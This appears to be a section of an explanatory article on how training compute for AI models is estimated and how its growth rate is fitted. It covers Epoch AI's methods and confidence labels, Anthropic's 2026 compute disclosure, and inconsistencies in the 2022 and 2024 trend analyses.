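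The curve's shape makes some scores much more informative than others. On a standard sigmoid between 0 and 100%, the logarithm of compute rises in proportion to ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. Going from 98% to 99% changes the estimated logarithm of compute about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

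The method assumes that the developer needed as much compute as others to reach a given score. If the developer's training methods are three times as efficient as theirs, the estimate will be about three times too high. To reduce this error for leading language models from 2024, Epoch fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so.

These estimates are unsuitable for studying how performance depends on compute, because Epoch derived the compute from the performance and the analysis would just recover the fitted curve. Readers can filter out such entries using the database's column for the estimation method.

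### Confidence labels

Epoch gives each entry a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value:

| Label | Interval | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Llama 2-70B | Meta published the chips, GPU-hours, parameters and tokens, so only utilization is uncertain |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | MedBERT, a model for medical records | Training took a week on one V100, but the unknown number format and tensor-core use could change the result fourfold |
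| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | GPT-4 | The training time and hardware come from second-hand reports |

The interval for a Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the Confident label allows more error than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues expected for most of their estimates in 2022. Each label covers parameters and dataset size as well as compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a low-confidence label because nobody knows the size of its dataset.

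### A test against Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates against a developer's own account. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training done after pretraining. Both men worked on the 2020 paper behind the shortcut for counting a language model's operations, so they are unlikely to have confused the units.

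One outside estimate shows how such an error can arise. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters, partly on the basis of what it would cost to run a model at Anthropic's prices, and 120 training tokens for each of them. The shortcut turns those inputs into the total:

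6 × 6.5 × 10¹¹ × (120 × 6.5 × 10¹¹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Overestimating the parameter count by 44% roughly doubles the compute estimate, because a larger model also gets more training data. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the total's agreement with that statement doesn't confirm them.

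The disclosure is a limited test. Anthropic gave an upper limit for "most" of its models, not a figure for each, although it added that many used "considerably less". Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions. An error by a factor of three or four would also fall well inside the interval for a Speculative estimate.

The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size, because if outsiders had made independent mistakes, some estimates would have been too low. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Greater efficiency would push up any estimate based on benchmark scores. Readers can test Epoch's own figures by filtering the database for Claude models from 2026 and counting those with values above 10²⁶.

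Errors of this size matter for regulation. IT之家 reports that Anthropic described a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, and that since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. An outside estimate of exactly 10²⁶ with a Confident label has an interval from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, so the model could be on either side of the higher threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass each of these thresholds, mainly from Epoch's estimates. If those estimates are too high for the largest models, the forecast starts from too high a count.

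### Asking developers to report compute

The simplest solution is for developers to publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which accompanied an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, asked researchers to do this consistently. It argued that the figures would help separate the effects of scale from those of better algorithms, help forecast new capabilities, and give regulators a concrete measure to use. It also offered a calculator to make reporting easier.

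Developers who don't want to calculate total compute could instead report the type and number of chips, the training time, the number format and the utilization rate. Epoch labels an estimate Confident when it has all of these, because it then doesn't have to assume anything. Its database currently has the chip type for 1,199 of 3,731 models, the number of chips for 860 and the training time for 558.

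Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by disclosing the information, but argued that the issue had become too important to keep it secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should also see how AI companies divide their compute between uses. That wouldn't reveal the training compute of any particular model. However, Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could let them check the figures it publishes.

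## Fitting growth rates to uncertain estimates

Once every system has a date and a compute estimate, the growth rate comes from fitting a straight line. Sevilla and colleagues used a log-linear regression:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date

The date is in years, a sets the height of the line, and the slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) that compute gains each year. A straight line for the logarithm means that compute itself multiplies by the same factor every year. A slope of 0.6, for example, converts like this:

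yearly growth = 10^0.6 ≈ 4.0 times

doubling time = 12 × log₁₀(2) / 0.6 = 3.61 / 0.6 ≈ 6.0 months

The paper rounds its slopes to one decimal place, so a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year could mean growth of anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 times per year. Calculating the slope from the doubling time is more precise. A doubling time of 5.7 months gives a slope of 3.61 / 5.7 = 0.63 OOMs per year, or growth of 4.3 times per year.

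### Bootstrap intervals

Sevilla's team used a bootstrap with 1,000 samples to see how far a slope might be off. For each sample, they drew systems at random from the group, allowing repeats, until they had as many as the group contained. They then multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 and refitted the line. The interval spans the middle 95% of the 1,000 slopes.

The random factor is log-uniform, meaning its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so halving an estimate is as likely as doubling it. The team chose a factor of two because its two methods of estimating compute had differed by at most about that much.

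When the slope is close to zero, the doubling time is unstable and the slope is easier to interpret. For 13 game-playing systems, the interval for the slope starts at about 0 OOMs per year, and the interval for the doubling time runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means compute was shrinking.

### Sorting systems by Z-score

Before fitting, Sevilla's team sorted the systems by Z-score, which compares a system's log compute with that of others from around the same time:

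Z = (log compute − mean of nearby systems) / standard deviation of nearby systems

The team dropped systems with a Z-score below −2. Many of these came from fairly new areas, such as poker or hide-and-seek. The team classed systems from after 2016 with a Z-score of 0.76 or more as large-scale, and the rest as regular-scale.

These thresholds are less objective than they look, because Sevilla and colleagues first marked outliers by eye on a chart and then chose thresholds that would pick out the same systems. The team acknowledges this and says it is not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

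### The 2022 results

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 times |

The early rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper starts the deep learning era in 2010, but a 2012 start barely changes the later rate.

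The middle row seems to mix several fits. Its fitted line runs from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but growth at the row's stated rate would cover that range in about five and a half years, not twelve. The end point and the wide interval look like those of a separate fit to 20 systems from 2010 to 2016, while the count of 72 matches regular-scale systems from 2012 onward. Elsewhere, the paper reports a fit to all 77 regular-scale systems from 2010 to 2022, with a doubling time of 5.6 months and an interval of 5.1 to 6.2. This fit supports the row's central estimate and has a narrower interval than the one in the main results.

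### How errors affect the slope

Independent errors have little effect on a slope fitted across nearly eight orders of magnitude. If the 98 systems in the paper's fit to all models from 2010 have dates with a standard deviation of about three years, random errors of up to a factor of two add an uncertainty of about 0.006 OOMs per year to a slope of about 0.65. The labels that Epoch AI now uses allow for larger errors, but even if every estimate had a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way, the added uncertainty would be only about 0.02. The scatter of the points around the line already includes these errors, so the bootstrap would reflect them even without the random factor.

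Errors that all go in the same direction can bias the growth rate if their size changes over time. If every estimate is twice the true value, the fitted line moves up and its slope stays the same. But if overestimation grows steadily from nothing to threefold over ten years, it adds log₁₀(3) / 10 ≈ 0.05 orders of magnitude per year to the slope. True growth of 4.0 times per year would then look like 4.5. This error is nearly as large as the statistical margin on the 77-system fit, and the bootstrap can't detect it because it draws each system's random factor independently.

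Such a drift is plausible because developers have become more secretive, so estimates for recent models depend more on guesswork, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that guesses about its models have mostly been too high. The 2022 guide's default number formats could also cause a drift. If FP16 is the default too often for work from 2019 onward, only the later estimates are inflated.

### How selection affects the slope

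Sevilla and colleagues considered how their results would change if the dataset had 1,000 systems instead of 123. Most of the added systems would come from less-cited papers and use little compute. If they were spread evenly over time, the trend line would move down but keep the same slope. However, obscure papers are easier to find if they are recent than if they are decades old. The team expected this imbalance to slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010. For recent years, they expected a shorter average doubling time, because training compute seemed to be growing faster for smaller systems than for the largest ones.

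The team also thought that favoring large, recent systems made its doubling times too long. That makes sense if the largest systems follow a separate, slower trend. But in a single line fitted to all the systems, extra high points near the end steepen the slope and shorten the doubling time.

The training-cost test in Epoch's current notability criteria raises the same problem, because it admits models partly for their compute. Its threshold rises with the record cost, so the compute of models that qualify only on cost will tend to grow with the frontier. If the test raised the average compute of models from the last three years by half an order of magnitude, in a dataset spread evenly over 15 years, the fitted slope would rise by about 0.03 orders of magnitude per year. That is enough to turn growth of 4.1 times per year into 4.4. Readers can measure the actual effect by refitting the line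 without models whose only notability label is training cost.

### Is there a separate large-scale trend?

Sorting systems by compute and then fitting a trend to their compute is risky. About 22% of a normal distribution has a Z-score above 0.76, so some systems would count as "large-scale" under this rule even if all systems belonged to one group. The remaining systems' closer fit to a line isn't evidence of two groups either, because removing the highest points reduces the scatter.

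The paper tests two lower thresholds on data from 2016 to 2022:

| Minimum Z-score | Large-scale systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) |

Sevilla and colleagues call the differences small, which is true relative to the intervals. But the test only moves the boundary between the groups, so it doesn't show that a boundary exists.

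The two trends also can't both continue. In the paper's fits from 2016 onward, the large-scale line starts over 1,000 times above the regular-scale line and ends about 30 times above it. If both trends continued, the regular-scale line would overtake the large-scale line in about 2027, which is impossible because a system must be well above average to count as large-scale. The team warned that the slower large-scale growth might be noise. It also suggested that companies might not publish their largest models, which would flatten the trend without any real slowdown.

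### Why OpenAI found faster growth

In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Sevilla et al.'s dataset gives a similar doubling time of 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) over nearly the same period, based on 31 systems from the image-recognition network AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017.

The difference lies in the period studied. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that either a single trend slowed after 2017, or large-scale systems split off from the rest in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed the two groups. They prefer the second explanation, partly because Lyzhov had found that OpenAI's single trend no longer held after 2017. They also point to a sudden rise in spending, with outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II.

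Their own fits suggest that the choice of systems also affects the estimated growth rate. Training compute doubles every 4.5 months across the 62 systems after AlphaZero, but a single line through all 93 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part. This is because the later line starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends, at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP compared with 10²¹. The drop is still about fivefold for regular-scale systems alone, so very large projects in 2017 can't fully explain it. The later part of the dataset probably includes more modest systems. If so, some of the apparent slowdown reflects which systems the team included.

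### Inconsistencies that affect replication

Anyone repeating the 2022 analysis has to choose between conflicting details in the paper:

| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Time window for Z-scores | Within 1.5 years in the methods; within 2 years in the definitions |
| Low outliers removed | 5 in the methods; 7 on a chart |
| Large-scale systems | 16 in the main results; 19 in the fits by period; 20 in the threshold test |
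| Start of the large-scale group | September 2015 in the main results; after 2016 in the selection rule |
| Doubling time before 2010 | 21.3 months in the results; 18 months in the conclusion |

The window is the most important of these because it affects every Z-score, and therefore which systems fall into each group. The count of 16 is also odd because it covers a slightly longer period than the count of 19. Removing 5 or 7 outliers from 123 systems should leave 118 or 116, but the fits before and after 2010 use 117 in total. These discrepancies don't change the broad result of slow growth before 2010 and much faster growth afterwards. They matter more for the large-scale trend, where two or three systems are a sizeable share of the data.

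### The 2024 refit

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than three times as many compute estimates for notable models since 2010. It found growth of 4.1 times per year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), close to the 4.4 times it quoted from the 2022 paper. This is good evidence that the overall rate didn't depend on the original choice of systems. Models released after February 2022 provide much weaker evidence on their own. Their training compute grew 4.4 times per year, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is consistent with a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

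Epoch also compared a single straight line with a line whose slope changes at some date, a line with a sudden jump, and a curve whose growth keeps accelerating. It judged them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The straight line had the best score, though the line with a jump scored better in 46% of bootstrap samples. A break is therefore possible but not clearly supported.

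To identify the largest models, Epoch replaced the Z-score rule with its top-ten definition of a frontier model. Training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 per year (4.9 to 5.7). On the same data, the old rule gives a factor of 3.7 (3.4 to 4.0). The two estimates differ by more than the width of either interval.

The new rule is less arbitrary, and the growth rate stays between 5.15 and 5.44 for any cut-off from the top five to the top 20. But the new rule has its own bias. The compute needed to enter an all-time top ten can only rise, and it rises partly because the database contains more models each year.

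Training compute can grow faster for one group of models than for the field while that group catches up, as happened with language models. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 per year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth for the ten largest slowed to a factor of about 5 per year after mid-2020, when they reached the overall frontier.

Epoch then tried to reproduce the training compute of later models by starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growing at 4 times per year, compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, but Epoch had fitted the growth rate to data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, it got 3.2 times per year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The GPT-4 estimate falls within this range, but the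 range is wide and the estimate is speculative.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have an unusual influence on these trends. According to Epoch AI, they were the first models to use more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before them. Points that far above the trend line affect its slope most when they fall near the beginning or end of the period. They make growth look faster in OpenAI's analysis, where they come at the end, and slower in the 2022 large-scale trend, where they come near the beginning.

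Epoch AI found a slowdown among frontier models around 2018, but the growth rate afterwards depends on whether these two systems are included and on the shape of the fitted line:

| Growth per year after the break | Slope changes, no jump | Jump allowed |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3 times (2.8–4.1) | 4.4 times (3.7–5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) | 4.8 times (3.8–6.0) |

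Epoch's preferred figure is 4.2 times. It left out the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which makes them untypical of modern machine learning. That reason would also apply to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two large game-playing systems from 2019, which Epoch kept. With the AlphaGo systems included, Epoch highlights 3.3 in its text, although the line with a jump, which gives 4.4, scores better by Epoch's measure. If we compare the best-scoring fit in each row, leaving out the AlphaGo systems makes little difference to recent growth. The intervals also need some caution because Epoch labels some of them 90% in one place and 80% in another.

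The database now has much lower values for both systems. In the data behind a later fit, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰, at least 150 and 290 times lower than before, respectively. Both are now below AlphaGo Lee, a 2016 version. The Epoch AI changelog, whose entries end in July 2025, contains no explanation for the change. Epoch may have stopped counting the simulated games, or the new values may be an error. Anyone who repeats the 2024 analysis with current data will find no AlphaGo outliers to exclude.

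### The latest growth rates

That later fit covers 428 notable models up to September 2025. Its results table lists growth of 4.7 times per year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), but the text above the table still gives 4.4.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) gives its most recent estimate for frontier language models: training compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, based on the five largest models at any time. This equals 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times per year.

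Recent growth may have been slower. If overestimation had risen to threefold between 2020 and 2026, the true rate would be about 4.2 times per year. The same Epoch summary, which dates from July 2026 or later, still lists xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5 times per year, the record a year later would have been about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that companies lacked the computing power to scale up pretraining while also running their models for users and doing experiments.

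The rate has nevertheless become a standard input for forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses a growth rate of about 5 times per year and projects that, if the trend continued until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more training compute. That is about five years of growth at Epoch's central rate. The lower and upper ends of Epoch's interval would give increases of about 1,000 and 7,800 times over the same period.
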